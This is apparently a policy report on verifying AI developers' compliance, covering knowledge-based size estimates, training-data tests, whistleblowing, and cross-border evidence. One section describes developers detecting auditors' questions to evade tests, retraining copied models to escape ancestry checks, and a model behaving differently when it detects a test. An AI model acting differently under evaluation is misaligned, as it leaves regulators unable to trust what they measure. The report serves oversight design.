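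Refusals also distort the result, because Li's scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer. Li estimates 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, which more often declined to answer when unsure. Anthropic probably didn't shrink the model by three-quarters. A developer that wanted its model to look small could train it to refuse obscure questions. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model is large than a low score is that it is small.

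*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a lower limit on a model's size. The method measures how often a model correctly predicts the next word in short fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which larger models remember better. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 models of known size, then tested it on 16 others that use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimated lower limit was correct for all 16. Like Li's method, it would fail if the developer hid what the model remembers.

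### Why size can't settle a compute threshold

Neither method can show whether a model crossed a legal compute threshold. Training compute depends on the number of parameters active for each token, while a model's knowledge depends more on its total number of parameters. Among models that use only part of their network for each token, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores and active parameters explained 41%. Li's test also doesn't directly measure how many tokens the developer used for training.

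Suppose Li's test estimates that a model has 1 trillion total parameters, with a range of 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. Suppose also that 3% to 20% of the parameters are active and that the developer trained on 10 to 40 trillion tokens.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 310 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Active share | 3% | 20% |
| Active parameters | 9.3 billion | 640 billion |
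| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The high case is about 275 times the low one. The low case is far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high case is above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The test could still expose a badly false declaration. If a developer declared 50 billion total parameters but the model scored like one with 1 trillion, the estimate would be 20 times the declared size. Li's largest overestimate for a model of known size was sevenfold, so the regulator would have good reason to ask for the model's files.

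### What was it trained on?

A model sometimes repeats long passages of its training data word for word, so a long exact match with a text can be strong evidence that the developer trained the model on it. Even if a model that had never seen a song's lyrics could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption, its chance of getting 60 words in a row right would be about one in a billion billion. The auditor has to switch off web search first, or the model may copy the words from a live page.

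A German court relied on this kind of evidence in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from all their training data. It also said users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to write.

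The Munich Regional Court compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that OpenAI was responsible for the answers. It largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

For a regulator, the claim for information may be the most useful part of the case. GEMA gathered its evidence without access to OpenAI's files, and that evidence helped it win a right to information that OpenAI would not otherwise have had to give. But the case was easier than many others would be, because OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data and the judges mainly had to decide whether the models had memorised them. The evidence was also limited. Popular lyrics appear on many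 websites, and a model's answer doesn't show which copy the developer used or whether it had a licence for it.

Most training data leaves no such trace. At four bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could store about 50 gigabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text take up roughly 40,000 gigabytes, so the model can memorise only a small part of that text. It is most likely to memorise passages that appear many times in the training data. A developer can also add a filter that stops the model from repeating protected text. A model's failure to recite a document is therefore very weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it.

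Membership tests check whether a model predicts a document better than it would have without training on it. This is hard to establish because some text, such as a cliché, is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on the document. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe dataset inference, which compares the suspected training documents with similar ones that the developer can't have had.

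A newspaper could test whether a developer trained on its work by holding back 500 randomly chosen articles and publishing the rest. If a model later predicted the published articles clearly better than the unpublished ones, the developer probably trained on the newspaper's work. The newspaper has to plan this in advance and keep the 500 articles secret, because a developer that obtained them could train on them too and remove the difference. The choice must also be random, because if the unpublished articles were newer, the model might predict them less well just because they mentioned recent events.

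### When the developer expects the questions

Many of these tests fail if the company recognises the auditor's questions and sends only those to the declared model. That may be easy. Tian found that a basic classifier could identify 98% of test questions of several common kinds while wrongly flagging only 1% of real users' requests. It identified no fill-in-the-blank factual questions when it had been given no examples of them, but 40% after it was given one. A regulator should therefore use questions that look like ordinary requests, keep them secret, change them often and send them from accounts that the company can't link to the regulator.

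Keeping the prompts secret matters for ancestry tests too. Hu and colleagues simulated a developer who retrains a copied model to escape detection. A developer who had the exact prompts could escape completely, but one who knew only the general method almost never did. *Stemma* takes its questions from a public collection, so a developer could retrain its model on all of it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they warn against using their results as the only basis for enforcement.

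Ordinary system prompts are a smaller problem for the better methods. *Stemma* still detected 93.5% of pairs of related models, at a 1% false-alarm rate, when the models had been given various roles, instructions or extra documents. Heavy further training is a harder problem because it can gradually erase the behaviours a model inherited.

A model can also behave differently when it detects a test, even if the company doesn't intervene. A two-sample test wouldn't reveal this, because the reference copy and the public copy would change their behaviour in the same way. The regulator could therefore confirm that it tested the right model and still be wrong about how the model behaves with customers.

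None of these tests can examine a model that the regulator can't query, such as Anthropic's internal "Model 2", which outsiders couldn't query. Even an ancestry test can't show that a developer used a secret model to train a public one unless the regulator has access to the secret model or its training data.

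## What insiders can reveal

The people who built a model can describe it even when its developer keeps it secret and outsiders can't query it. Building a large model takes many people. Baker and colleagues found that OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as data-centre workers and suppliers' staff.

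### Who would know

| What the developer hides | Who would probably know |
|---|---|
| The truth about a declared model, such as its origin or test results | Researchers and engineers who worked on it, and managers who approved the false statement |
| An undeclared run on known chips | Researchers on the hidden run or on the permitted work that disguises it, and staff who manage the chips |
| A hidden cluster | The researchers who use it, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, legal and purchasing staff |

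Many of these people would know only some of the relevant facts. An electrician may know that a building holds 5,000 AI chips but not what they are doing. A researcher may know all about a training run and assume that the regulator does too. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who spent March working on a training run would notice if the declaration left it out.

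Hiding a violation from other checks involves more people who could report it. A developer could put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and the staff of the company that built it would know about it. Defeating the security features of chips would probably require hardware security specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, so a verifier might be able to give most of them a chance to report violations.

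### How many people can keep a secret?

Suppose n people know about a violation and each independently has a probability q of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, the chance is about 95% with 300 people and 18% with 20. A 25% chance of detection was enough to make a violation unprofitable for the provider with the $50 billion turnover, and with q at 1%, the chance of a report reaches that level when 29 people know.

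The chance of a report depends heavily on q, the probability that any one person reports, and nobody has measured q for AI developers. If q is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 300 people reports is only 26%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues share an employer and often a view of its mission. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the staff are so loyal that nobody would report, and a 50% chance that each person would report with a probability of 2%. Each person's average probability of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report from 300 people falls from 95% to 50%. With 20 people, it falls only from 18% to 17%. Shared loyalty can therefore remove most of the advantage of a large workforce.

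One public dismissal may frighten everyone who hears about it into silence. A developer can also divide the work so that few people understand its purpose. If only 30 of the 300 people who contribute to a hidden run know what it is, the chance of a report is about 26%. But one person's report can encourage others to speak.

These differences affect how much the regulator can infer when nobody reports anything. If it initially puts the probability of a violation at 5%, silence from 300 independent people lowers that to about 0.3%, while silence from 20 lowers it only to about 4%.

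AI systems may reduce the number of people who know about a violation. If they did enough of the research and engineering to cut the human team from 300 people to 20, the chance that someone reports it would fall from 95% to 18%. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, builders and maintenance workers, so AI may reduce reports about hidden clusters less than reports about hidden runs in known data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A dishonest developer could leave out that training, but the people who left it out would also know about the violation.

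### What AI company insiders have disclosed

The best-confirmed disclosure concerned the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to promise never to criticise the company, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in equity. After journalists obtained the documents, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the clause that put the equity at risk, and the company released former employees from the promise.

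In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

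The next month, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and that the company had not told the public. OpenAI did not deny the breach and said it had informed its board. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

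Claims about computing power have been harder to settle. *Fortune* cited about half a dozen people who said that OpenAI's team working on how to control very advanced AI never received the 20% of computing power the company had promised it. Outsiders had no records to verify this, but a regulator with the compute accounts described earlier could have checked it.

Other insiders have offered warnings more than facts. In September 2026 a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over existential risk from AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such a warning may influence politicians, but it gives a regulator little to verify.

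None of these disclosures exposed an undeclared training run. There may have been none to expose, and an employee who knew of one would often have had no legal basis for saying that the developer should have declared it. The disclosures show that insiders can reveal rushed tests, security failures and restrictive contracts, but they are much weaker evidence that insiders would reveal a run that a developer was trying hard to hide.

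### Whistleblower law in the EU

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it anonymously, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to describe its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that people can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. A regulator can therefore ask for details that a first report may leave out, such as the date of a training run or the location of the chips.

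Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that an employer who punishes someone after a report must prove that the report was not the reason. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay. People can disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act, or at once if the public is in imminent danger. However, countries have written the directive into national law differently, and some may protect people less than it requires.

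The biggest gap in protection is geographical. A researcher in California can send a report to the AI Office but gets no EU protection from retaliation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have most of their staff in the United States. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies and advised the office on the channel, points out this gap in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). It is also unclear, according to Koivula and Koch, whether the directive protects someone who reports a risk from a model that the developer uses only internally.

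### Whistleblower law in the United States

California's SB 53 bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The statute, as published by FindLaw, also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

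According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a legal violation, but only staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Contractors are not protected, although developers often hire them to test models. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's own lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

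SB 53 doesn't require developers to declare every training run. An engineer who reported a secret run would therefore have to connect it to a false public statement, a missing report or a catastrophic danger. Using the internal channel first would also warn the developer, which could then delete its logs.

A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. It would cover former employees and contractors, and protect reports of breaches of federal law or of a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". An employee who won a case would get the job back and twice the lost pay. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposal was still pending in August, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

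In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but list several gaps. An employer could defend itself by arguing that it had responded to the danger, however weakly. The bill would not protect someone who reported a breach of a state law such as SB 53. Because outside evaluators work for another organisation, it might also fail to protect them from the developer they test. METR's staff inside Anthropic could be in that position, although they may know more about its models than many of its employees.

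Non-disclosure agreements can silence employees even if a court would not enforce them, because few employees want to bear the expense of testing them in court. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies to obstruct reports to the agency, including through such agreements. In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule, and Senator Grassley's office says that he wrote to Altman about them. The federal bill would prevent a contract from cancelling an employee's rights, but Gitau and colleagues want it to ban agreements that discourage reports.

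### Do rewards work?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC did. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. A likely reason is that American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, and the government pays for much of the country's health care. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

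They also found that speaking up often harmed employees' careers. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

The SEC pays people 10% to 30% of the fines that their information helps it collect, if those fines exceed $1 million. It awarded about $600 million in its 2023 fiscal year, which implies at least $2 billion in fines. It paid 68 people that year and received more than 18,000 new tips, so most tips earn nothing, and the agency needs a large staff to find the useful ones. Three people receive all the reports at the AI Office, according to AIWI.

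The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a similar programme since 2006. It has collected more than $6 billion with the help of informants and paid them more than $1 billion, but many have waited about ten years for their money. Neither agency's totals show how much it would have collected without the tips.

If rewards raised each person's probability of reporting from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one report from a group of 20 would rise from 18% to 46%. But a share of a fine is worth little if the fine is small. Under SB 53, 30% of the maximum fine would be $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Under the EU's AI Act, 10% of the maximum fine for the provider with the $50 billion turnover would be $150 million. The AI Office offers no rewards, and the American bill includes none.

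### Two bankers' secrets

Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS in Switzerland, told American authorities in 2007 how the bank helped clients hide money from the IRS. In 2009 UBS admitted helping clients evade tax, paid $780 million and later agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. Birkenfeld went to prison because he had concealed his dealings with one of his own clients. In 2012 the IRS paid him $104 million.

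The case shows why a regulator may want to reward people who took part in a violation, since they often know the most about it. It also shows the danger of leaving their legal position unclear. An engineer who helped to falsify training logs might stay silent if prosecution were the only certain result of reporting it. The regulator could offer immunity only to people who tell it everything they know.

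Heinrich Kieber took client records from LGT, a bank in Liechtenstein, and sold them to German intelligence for more than €4 million. In February 2008 German police, acting on these records, raided the home of the head of Deutsche Post. Economists Niels Johannesen and Tim Stolper later found that deposits in tax havens fell after the leak, and so did the share prices of banks known to help with tax evasion. Clients and investors apparently concluded that records from other banks might leak too.

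A confirmed report about one AI developer could similarly make others less confident in their own secrecy. But Kieber's records named the clients and could support a prosecution directly, while an engineer's memory of a secret run is weaker evidence unless the regulator can match it with logs, bills or saved weights. A single technician also probably couldn't smuggle out a frontier model's weights and data, and the regulator shouldn't want that, because a thief could intercept them. An inspector could usually work out where to look from a list of clusters, dates and project names.

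### Private interviews for everyone

Anonymous online channels offer less protection if an employer monitors its staff's computers or films their desks. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer send relevant employees, at regular intervals, to private meetings in a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everybody stays for the same length of time, whether or not they have anything to report. If 200 people attend and one reports a violation, the developer cannot tell from the attendance record who it was.

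At the meeting, the employee could read the relevant parts of the developer's declaration on a guarded computer. One representative each from the developer and the verifier would watch the employee without seeing the screen. The verifier would take only a hash of the files, to compare with the declaration it had already received. The employee could then tell the verifier in private if anything was wrong, without handing over any code.

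A developer might send the verifier only its most loyal staff, or impostors. The verifier could compare the names with research papers and social media profiles, and check that each person has the knowledge their job requires. Among suppliers, Amazon's cloud business and TSMC each have around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would have to choose the most relevant people and leave the others to use an anonymous channel.

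The content of a report can still identify its source. If only three people knew about a cluster, inspecting it the day after the report would put all three under suspicion. The regulator could wait, or request the logs of every cluster so that the request doesn't single that one out.

Interviews can also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. A verifier could ask 20 engineers separately what they worked on in March and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors for this purpose, because governments could abuse them.

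Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure that either would work against a small, loyal team. Even the Soviet Union, however, could not stop some of its weapons scientists from defecting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes using interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce a ban on certain AI research. Physical measurements would be less useful for enforcing such a ban, since researchers can develop a new training method without using many chips.

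### False reports and trade secrets

Employees can misunderstand what they see, and some have grudges. Suppose every developer has 300 employees, each with a 0.1% chance of making a false report if the developer is honest and a 1% chance of reporting a violation if it is not. About 26% of honest developers and 95% of violators would then face at least one report. If 5% of developers are violators, a developer that faces at least one report has only about a 16% chance of being a violator.

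A report is much more valuable if the regulator can check its details. Suppose the regulator can confirm a detail, such as an unlisted cluster, in half of true reports but only 5% of false ones. A single report that passed this check would raise the probability to about 66%. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only after independent confirmation, which would make it harder to profit from an invented story.

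Retaliation is difficult to prove because employers can usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the objection, and the executive disputes its explanation. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. The presumption would help honest employees, but it could also tempt someone who expected to be fired to file a weak report first.

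Developers have reason to fear that interviews will expose their trade secrets. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, the developer and the verifier would agree in advance on which questions the verifier may ask, and employees could tell the developer if the verifier went beyond them. With those limits in place, a developer that still refused to let its staff be interviewed would look more suspicious.

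## Obtaining evidence held in another country

An employee may tell a regulator exactly where the logs of a secret training run are stored, but the servers, the chips and the engineers who did the run may all be in another country. A regulator usually has no power to search a building or question a witness abroad, so it has to put pressure on someone within its jurisdiction or ask the other country's government for help.

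| Route | What happens | Rough time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a local affiliate | The regulator orders a subsidiary in its own country to produce the group's records | Weeks, or years if the company goes to court | The subsidiary may have no access to the records |
| Local representative | An agent that the developer had to appoint hands over documents | Days or weeks | The agent has only what the developer gave it |
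| Help from the other state | Officials there collect the evidence and send it | Months, sometimes more than a year | The other state can refuse |
| Restricting market access | The regulator blocks the product until the developer cooperates | Days to impose, possibly years to work | The developer may prefer to leave |

### Subsidiaries and representatives

American courts can order a company to produce records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the records are. A subsidiary whose staff can open the parent company's files may therefore have to produce them. A sales office that can't reach the research servers is much less useful, because the regulator can fine it and still get no records. It would help the regulator to check which systems the office's computers can open before the company has time to change the office's access.

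Under Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. But the provider chooses and pays the representative, and probably has no reason to show it training logs. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

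### Asking the other government

Mutual legal assistance treaties let countries help each other with criminal cases. A prosecutor sends a request to the justice ministry, which checks it and passes it to its counterpart abroad. Lawyers there check it again and, if necessary, ask a local court to order the company to produce the evidence. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Breaches of the AI Act normally lead to administrative fines, not prosecutions, so the European Commission could seldom use these treaties.

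The other government can also refuse to help, as the US Justice Department did in 2026 when French prosecutors were investigating Elon Musk's social media platform X. The prosecutors suspected abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data extraction, and the case later included Grok, the AI chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In February they raided X's French offices and ordered Musk to answer questions, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X* (2026). In March they alerted American authorities to a suspicion that someone had deliberately stirred up the controversy over Grok's sexual deepfakes to raise the value of X and xAI (Fortune, 2026).

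In April the US Justice Department refused to help the French prosecutors investigating X, calling the investigation a politically motivated attempt to regulate an American company. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) reports that the department rejected several requests, including one for interviews with Musk and other executives. France had more success in 2024 with Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. Police arrested him when he flew into Paris. But Lawfare points out that Durov is a French citizen, while Musk is an American whose government shares his outlook. The prosecutors could search X's offices in Paris, but they had no such power over its people and records in the United States.

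The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 covers civil and commercial cases. A court sends a letter of request to an authority in the other country, which passes it to a local court that collects the evidence under its own rules. A regulator would generally need a lawsuit to use the convention, and the other country might dispute that a regulator's lawsuit is a civil or commercial case. Article 23 also lets countries refuse requests for American-style pre-trial discovery, in which each side demands a wide range of documents from the other, and many countries have done so at least in part. The convention may therefore help a regulator get one named contract, but it is poorly suited to finding an undeclared training run.

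The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is faster, at least for American investigators, who can use a warrant to make an American cloud company hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have each signed one. These agreements cover only serious crime, and the foreign authority can't use them to target an American person or company. Britain therefore couldn't use its agreement to get OpenAI's training logs from Microsoft.

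### Ordered by one state, forbidden by another

Some countries have blocking laws, which forbid companies to give evidence to foreign authorities except through official channels. A French law of 1968, strengthened in 1980, covers economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical information. A person who breaks it can face six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company can be fined €90,000. France has rarely enforced it. The best-known conviction, in 2007, ended in a €10,000 fine.

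The US Supreme Court considered this law in *Aérospatiale* (1987). People injured in a plane crash in Iowa had sued two French aircraft makers, which argued that French law forbade them to hand over documents except under the Hague Convention. The court ruled that the convention was optional and that the French law did not take away an American judge's power to order disclosure. Before issuing such an order, the judge should weigh:

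- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- whether a refusal would harm American interests more than disclosure would harm those of the other country

A request for two months of job logs from one data centre would do fairly well on this test because it is specific and often only the developer has the logs. It would do worse on origin if the training took place abroad. A demand for "all records of undeclared training" would be much easier to resist, so a regulator that already knows which chips to ask about has a legal as well as a practical advantage.

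American courts also consider whether the company tried to comply. In a 1958 case about Swiss bank secrecy, the Supreme Court held that a judge should not dismiss a company's lawsuit over its failure to produce records if foreign law prevented it from producing them and it had made a real effort to get permission. The judge could still draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 is a more serious obstacle than the French law. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or enforcement agency without government approval. In serious cases they face a fine of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and can lose their business licence. American courts have not treated Chinese law as a complete excuse. Three Chinese banks refused to produce records in a North Korean sanctions case, arguing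 that the United States should use its legal assistance agreement with China instead. In 2019 an appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against them.

### The Nuctech mailboxes

The clearest recent conflict of this kind involves Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, but the same arguments would apply to an AI developer with servers in China. In April 2024 the European Commission, which suspected Nuctech of receiving unfair subsidies, inspected its Polish and Dutch offices and asked for the contents of employees' mailboxes. Nuctech replied that these were on its parent company's servers in China. According to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), by VBB, the law firm that represents Nuctech, the dispute covers 21 mailboxes, and exporting them required Chinese approval.

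Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand while it challenged the inspection. The court's president refused in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), reasoning that if the Commission could not ask for data held abroad, companies would have an incentive to store their data outside the EU to thwart investigations. Nuctech had not explained why its European staff couldn't reach the mailboxes, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers, or shown that it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) explains that a second judge rejected Nuctech's appeal in March 2025, partly because the risk of criminal punishment in China was too uncertain.

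At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech said it had handed over digital information to officials "under duress" (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*). The judges asked whether a company could undermine the EU's powers by how it set up its own computer system.

By then China had a stronger legal tool, Decree 835, which took effect on April 7 and lets the government declare that a foreign investigation exceeds the foreign state's proper jurisdiction. On May 15 the Ministry of Justice used it for the first time and banned everyone from helping the EU carry out the Nuctech demands. *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026) lists possible penalties including fines, trade restrictions and limits on entering or leaving China. Affected Chinese parties can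 also sue for damages in Chinese courts.

Nuctech now faced contradictory orders. *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) argues that the Chinese ban would not be a valid defence in the EU and that Nuctech can resolve the conflict only by asking the Chinese ministry for an exemption. As of June 2026, the General Court had not ruled on the main case. Simmons & Simmons expect the ruling to affect other laws that give the Commission similar powers, possibly including AI law.

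A ban like this makes a refusal much harder to interpret. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a violation at 5%, and that 95% of violators and 90% of honest developers would refuse to hand over logs that their government has told them not to share. A refusal then raises the probability only to 5.3%. The regulator could learn more by asking whether the developer applied for an exemption. If 80% of violators and 30% of honest developers would not apply, learning that a developer didn't apply raises the probability from 5% to about 12%. That is still weak evidence, and an honest Chinese company might reasonably fear annoying its own government by applying.

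### DeepSeek leaves the Italian app stores

In late January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, directly asked the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where the data came from and where it stored them. It also asked how DeepSeek trained its models and whether it had collected data from websites, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*.

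DeepSeek had 20 days to answer and did so in two, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). It said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but the Garante found that people in Italy were still using the web version, according to datenschutz notizen. The regulator concluded that the EU's data protection law did apply and that DeepSeek had broken its duty to cooperate. On January 30 the Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

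The Garante could establish that DeepSeek had users in Italy, because anyone there could open the website, but not how the company had trained its models. Its order penalised DeepSeek for its answer but did not obtain a better one. DeepSeek had little reason to reconsider, since Italy accounted for a small share of its users and anyone could download its main models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more paying customers in Europe, at least replied when the Commission questioned them in 2026.

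The Garante issued its order within days, while a request for legal assistance might have taken a year. Blocking a service whose developer won't explain it can protect users even without evidence from abroad, but it is a much less reliable way to obtain that evidence.

### Getty and the place of training

Even a developer that appears in court and answers questions can benefit from having trained its model abroad. In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers only copying in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to show that at least some of the training happened there.

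Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that by the trial in 2025, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training or development in the UK. Getty dropped the training claim, which also ended a related claim about its database. According to Travers Smith, Getty also abandoned its copyright claim over the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated, partly because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. The trial lasted three weeks and heard 19 witnesses and two experts, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, but the court never decided whether the training had been lawful.

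Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission in December to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

Getty's case against Stability failed because the law made the location of the training decisive, not because Stability refused to say what was in its training data. A developer can choose that location when it rents its chips. A regulator could get evidence of the location more easily than Getty did, for instance from a cloud company's billing records, but those records might only confirm that the law didn't apply. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because its duties apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer trained them. The Commission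 can therefore ask a developer in California about a training run in Texas, but it still has to get the developer to answer.

### How American inspectors got into China's audit firms

Market access worked as leverage in a dispute over inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies, wherever those firms are. China did not allow full inspections on its territory, and getting full access took "more than 15 years and an act of Congress", according to *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022).

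The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) determined that the Chinese authorities' position prevented it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. After that determination, more than 200 Chinese companies could lose their American listings.

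The two sides signed an agreement on August 26, 2022. PCAOB staff tested it by carrying out inspections in Hong Kong from September to November, National Law Review reports. They chose KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong without consulting the Chinese government. According to TMTPost, they saw complete working papers, kept the information they needed, and could take testimony from everyone who had worked on the audits. In December the PCAOB (2022) withdrew its finding against China and credited the law with giving it leverage.

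Once they had access, the inspectors found numerous deficiencies in the audits. Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, stressed that the decision concerned only whether the inspectors could do their work. The threat remained, because a new refusal would restart the time limit, which Congress shortened from three years to two later that month.

The agreement has held so far, and the PCAOB has used it to punish auditors as well as inspect them. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* shows that the board published its first inspection reports on Chinese firms in May 2023 and fined three firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million that November. In July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

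In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) notes that Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement at the time. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China.

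### Why the delisting threat worked

Chinese companies wanted access to the US stock market and could not easily replace it, because no other stock market is as large. The law also made the penalty automatic, so Chinese officials could not expect to persuade the SEC not to impose it, and they could see roughly when it would take effect. DeepSeek faced no comparable loss from Italy's order against it.

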